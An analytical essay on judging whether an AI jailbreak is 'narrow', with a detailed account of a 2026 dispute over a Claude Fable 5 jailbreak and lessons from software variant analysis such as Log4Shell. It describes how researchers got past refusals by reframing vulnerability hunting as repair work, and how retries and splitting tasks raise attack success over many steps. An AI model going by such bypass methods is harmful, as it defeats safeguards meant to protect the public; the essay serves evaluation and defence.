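# Checking developers' claims that a model vulnerability is narrow

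## What does it mean to call a model vulnerability narrow?

A model vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone get an AI model to do something its developer wanted to prevent. The models here are mostly large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and answer questions or write software on request. The strongest can also work as agents, which run a command, read the result and choose the next command, sometimes for hundreds of steps. A model that finds bugs for a programmer can also find them for a thief, so developers add safeguards, meaning anything intended to stop a model from giving harmful help.

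Safeguards usually come in layers. Developers train the model itself to refuse some requests, and many add a safety classifier, a separate system that monitors conversations and blocks requests or outputs it classifies as harmful. OpenAI's safety report *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes two such systems used in sequence. A fast one checks whether a conversation touches biology or cybersecurity, and a slower one reasons about whatever the fast one flags. OpenAI can also restrict or ban the user's account. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", which means that Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that an attacker who gets slightly past the point where blocking starts still gains nothing dangerous.

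A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Finding jailbreaks is a large part of red-teaming, which means testing a system by deliberately trying to make it fail. When a red-teamer reports a jailbreak, the developer has to decide how much it matters, and may conclude that the flaw is narrow. In its June 2026 dispute with the US government over the model Claude Fable 5, Anthropic called the reported jailbreak "narrow, non-universal". How reassuring such a claim is depends on what the developer means by "narrow", which can have at least six meanings.

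### The dimensions of scope

A failure's scope is the range of inputs that cause it. The failure may depend on one exact message, or it may still occur when the message is paraphrased or translated. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025), the Anthropic paper that introduced the company's current style of safety classifier, describes training classifiers on reworded and translated examples to cover more of these variations.

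A vulnerability can also be narrow in its breadth, meaning the number of distinct harmful tasks that one technique unlocks. This is probably what most people take "narrow" to mean. Safeguards can be much stronger for some kinds of task than for others. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on testing at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI, a government body), Davies reported that the team needed about five hours to jailbreak one model on biological misuse and about ten minutes on other harmful subjects. Davies attributed the gap to where companies had chosen to invest.

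A failure can also affect one model or many. *AI Security Leaderboard*, a 2026 comparison of models under systematic attack, found many wide-reaching jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The same model can also behave differently in different settings, such as a chat app, a programming interface or a coding tool. One report to Sharma and colleagues at first looked like a very broad jailbreak, but the cause was an error in how Anthropic had connected the system's parts, which let up to 128 tokens (word fragments) reach the user after the classifier had flagged the output. A flaw like that can affect any request that passes through the faulty connection, but it doesn't occur in settings where the connection works properly.

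The last two dimensions are reliability and time. A technique may work on every attempt or on one in a hundred. It may stop working after a patch and return a month later in an altered form. A flaw can be narrow in one dimension and wide in all the others, so readers learn little from a developer who calls a flaw "narrow" without naming the dimension.

### A shop, a chatbot and 24 boxes

For example, a shop's website might have a chatbot that knows three discount codes: a welcome code for new customers, a clearance code and a staff code. The chatbot must not reveal any of them. A customer gets it to reveal the welcome code and tells the shop.

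To find out how bad this is, the shop tries four wordings: the customer's original message, a paraphrase, a French translation and a version spread over several messages. It tries each wording for each code, on the model that runs the chatbot now and on the newer model the shop plans to adopt. That makes 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 combinations. Suppose the results look like this:

| Wording | Current model: welcome | Current model: clearance | Current model: staff | Newer model: welcome | Newer model: clearance | Newer model: staff |
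|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | leaks | holds | holds | holds | holds | holds |
| Paraphrase | leaks | holds | holds | holds | holds | holds |
| French | holds | holds | holds | holds | holds | holds |
| Several messages | holds | holds | holds | holds | holds | holds |

Two combinations out of 24 leak, both for the same code on the same model. "Narrow" is a fair word for that. But the results could just as well have come out like this:

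| Wording | Current model: welcome | Current model: clearance | Current model: staff | Newer model: welcome | Newer model: clearance | Newer model: staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | leaks | leaks | leaks | leaks | leaks | holds |
| Paraphrase | leaks | leaks | leaks | leaks | holds | leaks |
| French | leaks | leaks | leaks | leaks | leaks | leaks |
| Several messages | leaks | leaks | holds | leaks | leaks | holds |

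Now 20 of the 24 boxes leak. The customer saw only the top left box, which is the same in both tables. Each of the other 23 can leak or hold, so 2^23 different grids, more than eight million, fit the customer's report equally well.

The top row of the second table shows breadth, since one message extracts all three codes from the current model. Four different messages extract the same code in the first column, which shows robustness to rewording. A shop that blocks the customer's exact message stops the extractions in the top row, but the other three messages in the column still work.

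Even 24 boxes leave things out. Models answer with some randomness, so each box should hold a success rate. Results might also differ between the website and the phone app, and might change with next month's version of either.

### Capability gain is a separate question

Neither table shows how much money the shop could lose. If the welcome code appears in every newsletter, leaking it gives customers nothing new, however many wordings work. Leaking the staff code could be expensive if it takes 60% off, even if only one fragile wording extracts it. The equivalent measure for jailbreaks is capability gain, which is how much more a jailbreak lets an attacker do than other available tools already allow.

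In a draft framework for grading jailbreaks, Anthropic treats capability gain and breadth as separate criteria. It illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software. The flaw became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had led a model to discover it that month, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could find it, the capability gain would have been large. The same jailbreak producing the same output today would score zero for capability gain, because every scanner now detects Log4Shell.

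"Other models can do this too" is a claim about capability gain, while "it only works on this one request" is a claim about breadth. A developer can make both claims together, but evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

### Competing definitions

No agreed line separates narrow vulnerabilities from wide ones. In *Redeploying Fable 5*, Anthropic sorts jailbreaks into three kinds. A minor jailbreak gets a response that the classifiers would normally block but that lies in the safety margin and is very unlikely to be harmful. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a specific harmful behaviour, and Anthropic typically rates these as low to moderate in severity because the narrowness limits the attacker. A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviours. This is a sensible way to sort incoming reports, but "minor" describes harm while "universal" describes breadth, so a technique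 that unlocks a great many nearly harmless requests doesn't clearly fit any of the three kinds.

OpenAI focuses on how much work the attacker has to do. The GPT-5.6 card defines a universal jailbreak as one that can succeed across many different prohibited requests without being redesigned for each. The card gives no percentage for "many". The first-pass criterion for OpenAI's outside testers was prohibited output on "multiple examples", and OpenAI then ran promising attacks through longer tests.

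Sharma and colleagues set a higher bar for a universal jailbreak, which must work reliably, cover the vast majority of queries in a specific domain, and yield highly detailed information. They derive these conditions from the needs of a non-expert attacker trying to carry out a complex scientific process. The attacker cannot check the answers, so they must be reliable. The process has many steps, so the jailbreak must cover nearly all of them. The answers must also be detailed, because general knowledge is not enough to carry out a technical procedure. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) is the only one of the four to set a numerical threshold, a success rate above 75% in at least one of the misuse domains tested.

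These differences can change how a real result is classified. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a model protected by an early version of their classifiers. They gave participants ten forbidden questions and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. After an estimated 3,000 hours or more, no one had got the model to answer more than six of the ten in as much detail as an unguarded model would give. Suppose a single technique produced six such answers. It would not be universal by Sharma and colleagues' standard and would miss a 75% threshold, but it would pass OpenAI's first screen. Hardly anyone would call a technique narrow if it worked on six out of ten questions about weapons of mass destruction, so showing that a jailbreak is not universal does not show that it is narrow.

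More recently, Anthropic wrote in the executive summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 that it has found no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak". Severity in Anthropic's draft framework combines breadth with other criteria, so a reader cannot tell from that sentence alone whether anyone found a universal jailbreak.

### Do narrow jailbreaks matter less?

In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI says that for cyberattacks it is "comparatively less concerned" with jailbreaks that work on only one task, because serious help with an attack takes dozens to hundreds of turns between the attacker and the model. It argues that if every turn needs its own jailbreak, the model performs worse and the attacker's cost "increases exponentially".

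Suppose a task has 50 steps, each of which must get past the safeguards, and each step succeeds with probability p regardless of the others. The whole task then succeeds with probability p^50, which is about 0.5% if p is 0.9 and about 60% if p is 0.99. So a jailbreak that works well on single requests can be nearly useless over a long task, while a slightly more reliable one can be very dangerous.

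In OpenAI's own tests, the best universal jailbreak from its automated search let the model solve 83.0% of the tasks in CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity exercises, when blocking was switched off. With the safeguards running, the model solved 10.0% of the tasks using the same jailbreak, and 0% after OpenAI added further protections. If even a universal jailbreak becomes that much less effective over hundreds of interactions, a narrow one should do worse.

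But the calculation assumes that one failure ends the attack. Let the attacker try each step twice, and a 0.9 chance per step becomes 1 − 0.1², or 0.99, which brings the whole task from 0.5% to 60%. A third try brings it to about 95%. The cost changes just as sharply. An attacker who can pick up where they left off needs about 56 attempts on average to get through 50 steps at p = 0.9. One who must start again after every failure needs about 1,930. "Exponentially" is right for the attacker who has to start again, and wrong for the one who can resume. A good deal of the argument therefore rests on whether the developer notices failed attempts and bans the account, which has little to do with how narrow the jailbreak is. (Retries also help less than these figures suggest if the safeguards block the same step every time.)

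Attackers also don't need the jailbroken model for every step. Suppose 40 of the 50 steps are ordinary programming that any model will do for anyone. The jailbreak then has to work on only the other ten, and at 90% per step, the chance that all ten succeed is about 35% (0.9^10). A skilled attacker who is stuck at one point needs it for only that step, and succeeds 90% of the time. Under Anthropic's draft framework, a single output, such as a new critical vulnerability in widely deployed software, can justify raising the severity rating even if the technique behind it is narrow or unreliable.

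OpenAI moved in this direction later in 2026. Its system card for GPT-6 Astra, a model with much stronger hacking abilities, lists repeated attempts among the threats OpenAI plans for, along with users who combine individually permissible steps across sessions, accounts and tools. OpenAI still gives priority to broadly reusable attacks, but it also considers task-specific failures that enable "a consequential step" towards severe harm. This seems the better position, because the many-step argument holds for a novice who needs the model's help throughout and loses everything when a step fails, but is weak for an expert with one hard problem.

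### What a single report can and cannot show

To call a flaw narrow is to claim that no wider form of it exists. If a customer gets a shop's model to reveal the welcome code, studying that leak alone can't show whether the model would leak other codes. Blocking the customer's message and confirming that the block works only tells the shop more about the same case. A single leak of another code, such as the staff code, would refute the claim that only the welcome code is at risk.

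*Security Science (SecSci), Basic Concepts and Mathematical Foundations* (2025) adapts a remark by the physicist Richard Feynman about scientific theories to argue that tests can prove a system insecure but never prove it secure, because someone may later try a wider range of attacks. It also says that every security claim has a limited lifetime.

How easily a counterexample can refute a developer's claim depends on how the claim is phrased. One success on another request refutes "It works on this request and no other." "It is not universal" is much harder to refute. Under a 75% threshold, a technique could succeed on 74 requests out of 100 and the statement would still be true. If the claim is about a closed list, someone can check every item. The shop can do that with its 24 boxes, but nobody can check every sentence a customer might type.

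In every round of testing before the launch of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity tasks, often within hours. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks UK AISI had reported, but UK AISI still expected further red-teaming to find similar ones.

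## What happened when Anthropic called a Fable 5 jailbreak narrow?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. The two share one underlying model but have different safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive security work, through Project Glasswing. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public, with safety classifiers meant to stop users from using the model's unusual skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. When a classifier blocks a request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead.

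Anthropic said at launch that probably no model can be fully resistant to jailbreaks, and testers had already found small gaps in the safeguards. SC Media, citing Fable 5's system card, reported that a public bounty programme drew about 100,000 attempts, which produced no universal jailbreak and two task-specific ones on fairly simple tasks.

### From launch to shutdown and back

Within two days of the launch, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, got Fable 5 to do security work that it refused when asked directly. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, reported that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the finding with White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and the two spoke that day. At least five other companies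 also called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

An Anthropic source told Axios that at 1 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. It cited a national security threat but gave no details. An export control directive followed at 5:21 p.m. in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the directive required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. The programmer Simon Willison had a script sending Fable 5 a greeting every minute or so. According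 to the log in Willison (2026), *15 posts tagged “jailbreaking”*, the first failure came at 9:59 p.m.

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but the talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday, June 16. The government cleared Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Fable 5 became available again to users worldwide on July 1.

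### Anthropic's account

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on the evening of the shutdown, described the problem as a "narrow, non-universal jailbreak" that amounted to asking the model to read a specific codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic also said the technique had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without any bypass. From these two claims, it concluded that a recall was unjustified and that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic went further in conversations with officials, telling them, according to Axios, that the finding did not demonstrate any flaw in Fable 5's safety systems.

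Anthropic was not certain it had reviewed the right report. The government had given it only verbal evidence. In the copy of the statement that Willison saved that evening, Anthropic says it has reviewed "the report". The later version changes this to "a report that we believe is the basis of the government's directive". So the first public claim that the jailbreak was narrow rested on a guess, probably correct, about which jailbreak the government meant.

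### The government's account, and Amazon's

The government's case is harder to reconstruct because most of it came from unnamed officials. The clearest on-the-record statement is from Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls. When a member of Congress asked in July about Jassy's call, Kessler denied that the order was based on a phone call. S&P Global (2026) quotes him as saying that the order was based on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". He said that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's testing body for advanced AI, was responsible for assessing models.

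The day after the shutdown, White House adviser David Sacks wrote in a post quoted by Business Recorder that officials had acted "reluctantly" after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "refused" to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. A source close to Anthropic denied this in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). In the same article, an administration official complained that Anthropic knew a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway, while Anthropic said the government had explicitly approved the release. Another official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set.

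Together, these remarks make a reasonable argument, though no official combined them in public. Fable 5 has the same underlying abilities as Mythos 5, and only the safeguards keep the public from using those abilities. If researchers got past the safeguards within two days, officials had grounds to doubt the safeguards, even if the researchers then did little with that access.

Anthropic replies that the jailbreak got past only the outer edge of its classifiers, which include a safety margin, so the person using it was still far from anything dangerous. Both this account and the opposing one are coherent. Choosing between them requires knowing how far into the model's abilities the technique reached, and there is little public evidence on that.

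Amazon has said the least. Its spokesperson told several news outlets that governments often ask for its advice on security risks and that it doesn't share the details. Two people familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that Jassy also stressed to Bessent a concern about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, including those from other labs. If so, Jassy did not present the danger as unique to Fable 5, which would be hard to square with an order aimed at a single company. It would also count against calling the jailbreak narrow, because a weakness shared by every leading model is very broad in one respect, the number of models it affects.

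### What the Amazon researchers did

The Amazon report has not been published. Much of what the public knows about its contents comes from Anthropic and from Katie Moussouris, founder of the security firm Luta Security and a co-author of the international standards on disclosing software flaws. Anthropic sent her the report privately and asked for her opinion. She told The Atlantic, in a passage Willison quotes, that Anthropic was not paying her for that opinion.

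In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris writes that the researchers used open-source code with publicly catalogued flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus to look for security problems, and Fable 5 refused. They then presented the job as ordinary repair work, and the models complied. Over several manual steps, the researchers turned the output into scripts for testing the repairs. Moussouris told the Washington Examiner (*Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, 2026) that the report discussed no new vulnerabilities in real code, though the scripts could be turned into "proof of concept code", which shows that a flaw can be exploited.

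Moussouris does not consider this a bypass. Defenders need a model that can find a bug, fix it and test the fix, and in Moussouris's view the requests worked because they were defensive. Moussouris therefore argues that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed", and that any attempt would make the model worse at defence. Moussouris is well qualified to judge this, but Anthropic chose Moussouris to read the paper, and no other outside expert appeared to have seen it at the time. Dozens of other security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports their argument that other commercial and open-source models could reproduce the results. Moussouris notes that these colleagues had not yet read the paper, so their letter is informed opinion about what current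 models can do and can't count as a second review of Amazon's evidence.

Anthropic disclosed on June 30 that, in one case, Fable 5 had produced code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability. Its June 12 statement had left this out. After the relaunch, Anthropic published a list of what Fable 5's classifiers should and should not block, which allows fixing simple or already identified flaws but not exploit development. Anthropic described everything the Amazon researchers obtained as "routine defensive cybersecurity work". Most of it was work that Anthropic wants Fable 5 to do, but the exploit code arguably was not. The difference may be small, because programmers often test a patch with a script that triggers the original flaw. Still, demonstrating an exploit is a different kind of task from repairing a flaw, so it adds to the technique's breadth.

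### Rerunning the tasks on weaker models

Anthropic's main evidence comes from giving the report's tasks to other models in the two weeks after the shutdown. Many less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model. Every model Anthropic tested could also write the exploit demonstration. Anthropic names eight, down to Claude Haiku 4.5, which is small and cheap.

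The comparison is good evidence on capability gain for those tasks, since an attacker who could already get the same answer from Haiku 4.5 gains nothing by jailbreaking Fable 5. However, Anthropic gives no success rates, so a weaker model that "could" find a flaw might have done so every time or once in twenty tries, a difference that would matter to an attacker. The comparison also doesn't test breadth. Fable 5's classifiers don't screen requests to GPT-5.5, so GPT-5.5's success can't show how many other requests the technique would get past them.

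The tasks may also have been too easy to answer the question that worried the government. Suppose there are 100 flaws in some collection of software. Any good model can find 70 of them, and only a model at the level of Mythos 5 can find the other 30. Perhaps the technique gets Fable 5 to reveal only the easy 70. Perhaps it gets Fable 5 to reveal all 100. Now the researchers try the technique on ten flaws, all of them easy. Fable 5 finds all ten whichever possibility is true, and so do the weaker models. Someone who began by giving each possibility a 50% chance should end in the same place:

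0.5 × 1 / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.5

The informative experiment is to try the technique on the 30 hard flaws. If Fable 5 revealed even one of them, that would disprove the idea that the technique reaches only easy flaws. If it revealed none of 20 flaws that Mythos 5 finds reliably, that would be strong evidence against the idea that the technique unlocks everything. Anthropic has both models and could run this experiment. In its post, Anthropic describes reruns of the reported tasks and concludes that the technique "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities". With ten easy flaws, that conclusion would be true whether the technique reaches only easy flaws or unlocks everything.

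There is some reason to expect the harmless answer, because Fable 5's classifiers check the model's outputs as well as the user's requests. They might stop a reply that described a very complex flaw even if the request looked innocent, and Anthropic says it aims to block that sort of finding. Anthropic hasn't published test results showing whether the classifiers would have done so here.

### The new classifier and the 99% figure

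Anthropic maintained that the technique was harmless but trained a new classifier to stop it. The company reports that this classifier blocks "the specific technique described in the Amazon report" in over 99% of cases. It says that in the remaining cases, the model may give information that is not detailed enough to help an attacker.

The figure indicates whether someone who repeats what Amazon did will succeed, but it is weak evidence about someone who does something similar. Anthropic does not describe the cases behind the percentage. They might be the same request run a thousand times, the request applied to a thousand different programs, or many rewordings of it. A rate of 99% would mean something different in each case, and only a test of many rewordings would reveal much about variants.

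Anthropic admits that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. A filter that recognised only Amazon's exact wording would be unlikely to do this, so the classifier probably catches at least some variants. Anthropic did block the reported technique, which Moussouris had thought could not meaningfully be done, but the change made the model less useful to ordinary programmers, as Moussouris had predicted. How much less useful is unclear, because Anthropic gives no figure for the extra false alarms.

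The fix is also hard to reconcile with the claim that there was nothing to fix. When the new classifier blocks a request, the request goes to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic found could identify the same vulnerabilities. For the flaws in Amazon's report, the block therefore protects nobody, because the user can get the answer from Opus 4.8. The classifier adds much safety only if the technique could also have exposed flaws that Opus 4.8 can't find, which would mean the technique reached further than the reruns showed. Anthropic may have built the classifier as a precaution against that possibility, or because the government would not lift the controls without it. Both would be sensible reasons, but neither is evidence that the jailbreak was narrow.

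### What CAISI concluded

The most independent testing in the case came from government researchers at CAISI, who tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the change. Anthropic writes that they agree the safeguards are "extraordinarily strong". Their judgement carries some weight because CAISI, which is part of the department that had ordered the controls, had no obvious wish to embarrass it. But the statement is Anthropic's paraphrase, published on the day the two sides settled, and it doesn't include the hours of testing, the tasks, the number of attempts or the success rates.

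It is also a judgement about the safeguards as a whole. Safeguards can be extremely strong overall and still have one weakness that works on every kind of request they are meant to block. Learning the scope of Amazon's technique required testing where else that technique worked, and there is no public information on whether CAISI did this.

Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) gives a less flattering account. A US official said that the government ran its own tests once it became clear that the issue needed attention. The official also said that CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA) told Anthropic its first changes weren't good enough, and that Anthropic then made more. This is compatible with CAISI's praise, since testers can think highly of a system and still find a particular fix inadequate.

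The official didn't say why they rejected the first repair, and the reason matters. If Amazon's exact technique still got through too often, the rejection shows only that the repair was weak. If government testers got through by changing the technique a little, the failure was wider than the original report had shown, and the claim of narrowness was wrong in at least one respect. The NSA was also not neutral. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that it had been pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out.

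When Commerce lifted the controls, it did not endorse Anthropic's description of the jailbreak as "narrow". Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Lutnick's announcement, which mentions an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models. In export law, diversion means goods reaching people who should not have them. Lutnick also wrote in a letter, described by DW, that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively. A regulator could accept those terms and still think the original flaw was broad.

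### Narrow in targets, or only in harm?

Anthropic described the jailbreak as a request about "a specific codebase". Every use of the jailbreak fits that description, because the user has to supply some code, but this doesn't show that the technique depends on which code the user supplies. The researchers got results on both published open-source programs and programs they had written themselves. Moussouris defends Fable 5's behaviour as harmless, on the grounds that the model complied because repairing code is a normal thing to ask for. If that explanation is right, the technique should work on most codebases.

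The technique looks narrower when measured by the number of tasks it made possible. According to public accounts, it got Fable 5 to find flaws, repair them, write test scripts and, in one case, demonstrate an exploit. Nobody has reported that it also got the model to write ransomware, hide an intruder's tracks or break into a live network, all of which the classifiers are supposed to block. This is only weak evidence that the technique is narrow, because nobody has said publicly that the Amazon researchers tried those tasks.

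How much the range of targets matters depends on what an attacker gains from each one. Suppose an attacker runs the technique on 1,000 codebases. If Fable 5 reveals only flaws that Opus 4.8 would have found anyway, the attacker gains nothing, and the technique is harmless even though it works on many targets. But if one codebase in a hundred contains a serious flaw that only a Mythos-level model can find, and the technique reveals it, the attacker gets ten such flaws. Anthropic's best defence was therefore the one about capability gain, and the reruns supported it only for the flaws that Amazon happened to test.

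Anthropic seems to have moved towards this view. On June 12 it called the jailbreak narrow. On June 30 it wrote that the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported so far were "minor", the least serious of its three categories. In the severity scale it drafted afterwards, breadth includes the number of distinct targets a technique works on, so a request that succeeds on any codebase would count as fairly broad. "Minor" is better supported than "narrow", and it would also have been the better word on June 12, when officials were already complaining that Anthropic had dismissed the finding as isolated.

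### Pliny's claim and the ones that followed

Another reported jailbreak, besides Amazon's, came from Pliny the Liberator, a well-known jailbreaker who announced on X shortly after the launch that Fable 5 had been "liberated". The posts included screenshots of answers on cybersecurity, chemistry, psychological manipulation and explosives, along with what Pliny said were the model's internal instructions. Pliny was claiming a broad jailbreak, since the answers covered several unrelated subjects. The security writer Bruce Schneier accepted the claim, writing in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) that the restriction on creating cyberattacks "was bypassed within days".

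SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Anthropic disputed nearly all of Pliny's claims. Anthropic said that some of the outputs did not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained general information available in public sources. It said Pliny had bypassed the model's conversational refusals, a weakness nearly all language models share, but that the classifiers, which run separately, were still working. It added that a wider review of recent usage showed no sign of anyone getting past the safeguards to produce truly dangerous content.

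The point about the wrong model is plausible, because blocked requests on sensitive subjects go to Opus 4.8, and a user could easily mistake its answers for Fable 5's. But an outsider can't check this from screenshots, and Pliny doesn't have Anthropic's usage records. The point about public information is easier for others to assess, since any chemist or security researcher can judge from an answer whether it would help someone.

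Anthropic's reply also relied on a demanding definition. It told SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak must get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help with high-risk activities. Amazon's technique would not be a jailbreak by that standard, but within days Anthropic was calling it a "potential narrow jailbreak". By the end of the month, Anthropic had a named category for jailbreaks that do no harm. A company that defines jailbreaks by their harm will count few harmless ones, so its total will look reassuringly low.

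0DIN, a company that collects jailbreaks from a community of researchers and sells security services, said eleven techniques already in its catalogue worked on Fable 5 within hours of release. It called eleven a minimum because the shutdown ended its testing. The company has a commercial reason to want a high number, and the count doesn't show how many tasks each technique unlocks or how much harm it allows.

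A more systematic test, *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), appeared on June 16. It used four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, and three other models judged each apparent success by majority vote. Both Claude models resisted most attacks. The successes came mainly from attacks that adapt over repeated attempts, while fixed ways of disguising a request almost never worked. The study's abstract describes the remaining weakness as larger than the overall figures indicate. Averages can mislead because a model can resist nearly all attacks overall and still fail often against one persistent kind.

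Jailbreak claims continued under the new classifier. On July 4, three days after the relaunch, Red Hot Cyber's *Fable 5 Hacked Again After 48 Hours* (2026) relayed a thread by another security researcher, Vitto Rivabella, who reported a partial success after many attempts. The outputs reportedly included disinformation and some potentially harmful material, but Rivabella also found the system hard to jailbreak reliably. Nobody has publicly confirmed the result. Even if the report is accurate, the technique was unreliable and took a lot of effort, which is roughly what Anthropic had said it was aiming for.

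None of these claims amounts to a universal jailbreak by Anthropic's definition. Anthropic wrote on June 30 that nobody had found one for Fable 5, and nobody has publicly confirmed one since, for that model or its successors. However, outsiders have had fewer chances to look. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic did not give the next version, Fable 5.1, to UK AISI for testing before release.

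## How do testers search for variants of a reported failure?

A variant is a changed form of a reported failure that may share its cause. Anthropic's public evidence on Fable 5 did not show how many variants Amazon's technique had, and the only way to find out is to search for them. Software security teams have long done this kind of search, which they call variant analysis, and much of their method also applies to language models.

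### Variant analysis in software

A bug report usually comes with one input that triggers the bug. Programmers can block that input, or they can find the mistake in the code that makes it dangerous, which security researchers call the root cause. Once they know the root cause, they can search for the same mistake elsewhere and for other inputs that trigger it. Stone (2021), in *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020*, calls a patch correct if it stops all exploitation of the bug, and comprehensive if it applies that fix everywhere the bug occurs. Stone worked at Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software.

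One of Stone's examples is FreeType, a library that many programs use to draw fonts. In 2014 a Project Zero researcher reported that an oversized image inside a font could make FreeType reserve too little memory. FreeType's developers added a check to reject oversized images, but it ran after FreeType had cut the image's width and height down to smaller numbers, so some very large images passed. In 2020 attackers used that gap against Chrome users. The developers then added almost the same check a few lines earlier, which would have prevented both flaws if they had put it there in 2014.

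Many zero-days, which are flaws that attackers exploit before a fix is available, have been variants of known flaws. Of the 24 zero-days that defenders caught in use in 2020, Stone found that six were closely related to flaws that were already public. Some attackers had changed only a line or two of code to get a working exploit. For the first half of 2022, Stone (2022) counted at least nine variants of previously patched flaws among 18 zero-days, and four of the nine were variants of zero-days from 2021. Google's *The ups and downs of 0-days* reports 17 variants among 41 zero-days for the whole of 2022.

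These shares don't show how often a patch is incomplete, because they leave out all the patches that held. If vendors patched 2,000 flaws and 17 of those patches left a variant that attackers later used, more than 99% of the patches would have held, yet the 17 variants would still make up 41% of that year's zero-days. The counts also include only detected attacks, and defenders who know a bug may be better at spotting its variants. But they do show that attackers find variants that vendors have missed, sometimes with very little effort.

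*ContraFix* (2026), a paper on automatically repairing software vulnerabilities, describes repairs that passed their tests but were incomplete. It recommends searching "sibling functions", meaning other parts of the program that handle the same data or apply the same format rule.

### Log4Shell's incomplete fixes

Log4j is a free tool that programs use to keep a record of events, including text that visitors type in. It also expanded certain codes in that text, and one kind of code made it fetch data from another server. This flaw, known as Log4Shell, let an attacker who got such a code into the log make the program run the attacker's own software.

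An engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba privately reported the Log4j flaw on November 24, 2021, according to the US government's Cyber Safety Review Board. Log4j's volunteer maintainers at the Apache Software Foundation released a fix, version 2.15.0, on December 10, earlier than planned, because people were already discussing the flaw publicly and exploiting it. The new version stopped expanding codes in logged messages by default and was meant to limit connections to the local machine.

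Within days, researchers found another route. Programs can attach extra details to each log entry, such as a login name. If an administrator had changed the default log format in a particular way, a code hidden in those details still worked. *Apache Log4j CVEs*, an early public statement from the Apache Software Foundation, said that this could allow a denial-of-service attack, which makes a program crash or stop responding. Apache first rated the flaw 3.7 out of 10 on the standard severity scale. It raised the score to 9.0 after security experts found ways around the limit on connections that let attackers steal information and, in some environments, run their own code remotely.

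More flaws followed. The table's dates come from the Cyber Safety Review Board, and its scores come from the Apache Software Foundation's *Apache Log4j Security Vulnerabilities*. CVE numbers are the standard identifiers for publicly listed flaws.

| Flaw | Published | What an attacker could do | Score | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2021-44228 (Log4Shell) | December 10 | Run code remotely | 10.0 | 2.15.0, incompletely |
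| CVE-2021-45046 | December 14 | At first "denial of service", later also run code remotely | 3.7, then 9.0 | 2.16.0 |
| CVE-2021-45105 | December 18 | Crash the program | 5.9 | 2.17.0 |
| CVE-2021-44832 | December 28 | Run code remotely, but only with permission to edit the logging settings | 6.6 | 2.17.1 |

Apache initially said that CVE-2021-45046 occurred only in some non-default configurations and could only cause a denial of service. It was right that only some configurations were affected, and at one point had to shorten its list of vulnerable ones, but it badly underestimated the harm the flaw could cause. A flaw that affects a narrow set of configurations can still deserve a severity score of 9.0, which people learned in this case by continuing to attack the patched version.

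Apache also withdrew some of its advice to users who couldn't upgrade. It had suggested a setting that turned off the expansion of codes in messages, but other parts of Log4j could still expand them. Version 2.16.0 removed the message feature, which is a much stronger fix because it closes every route to the feature, including any that nobody has found yet.

### Why causes are harder to find in a language model

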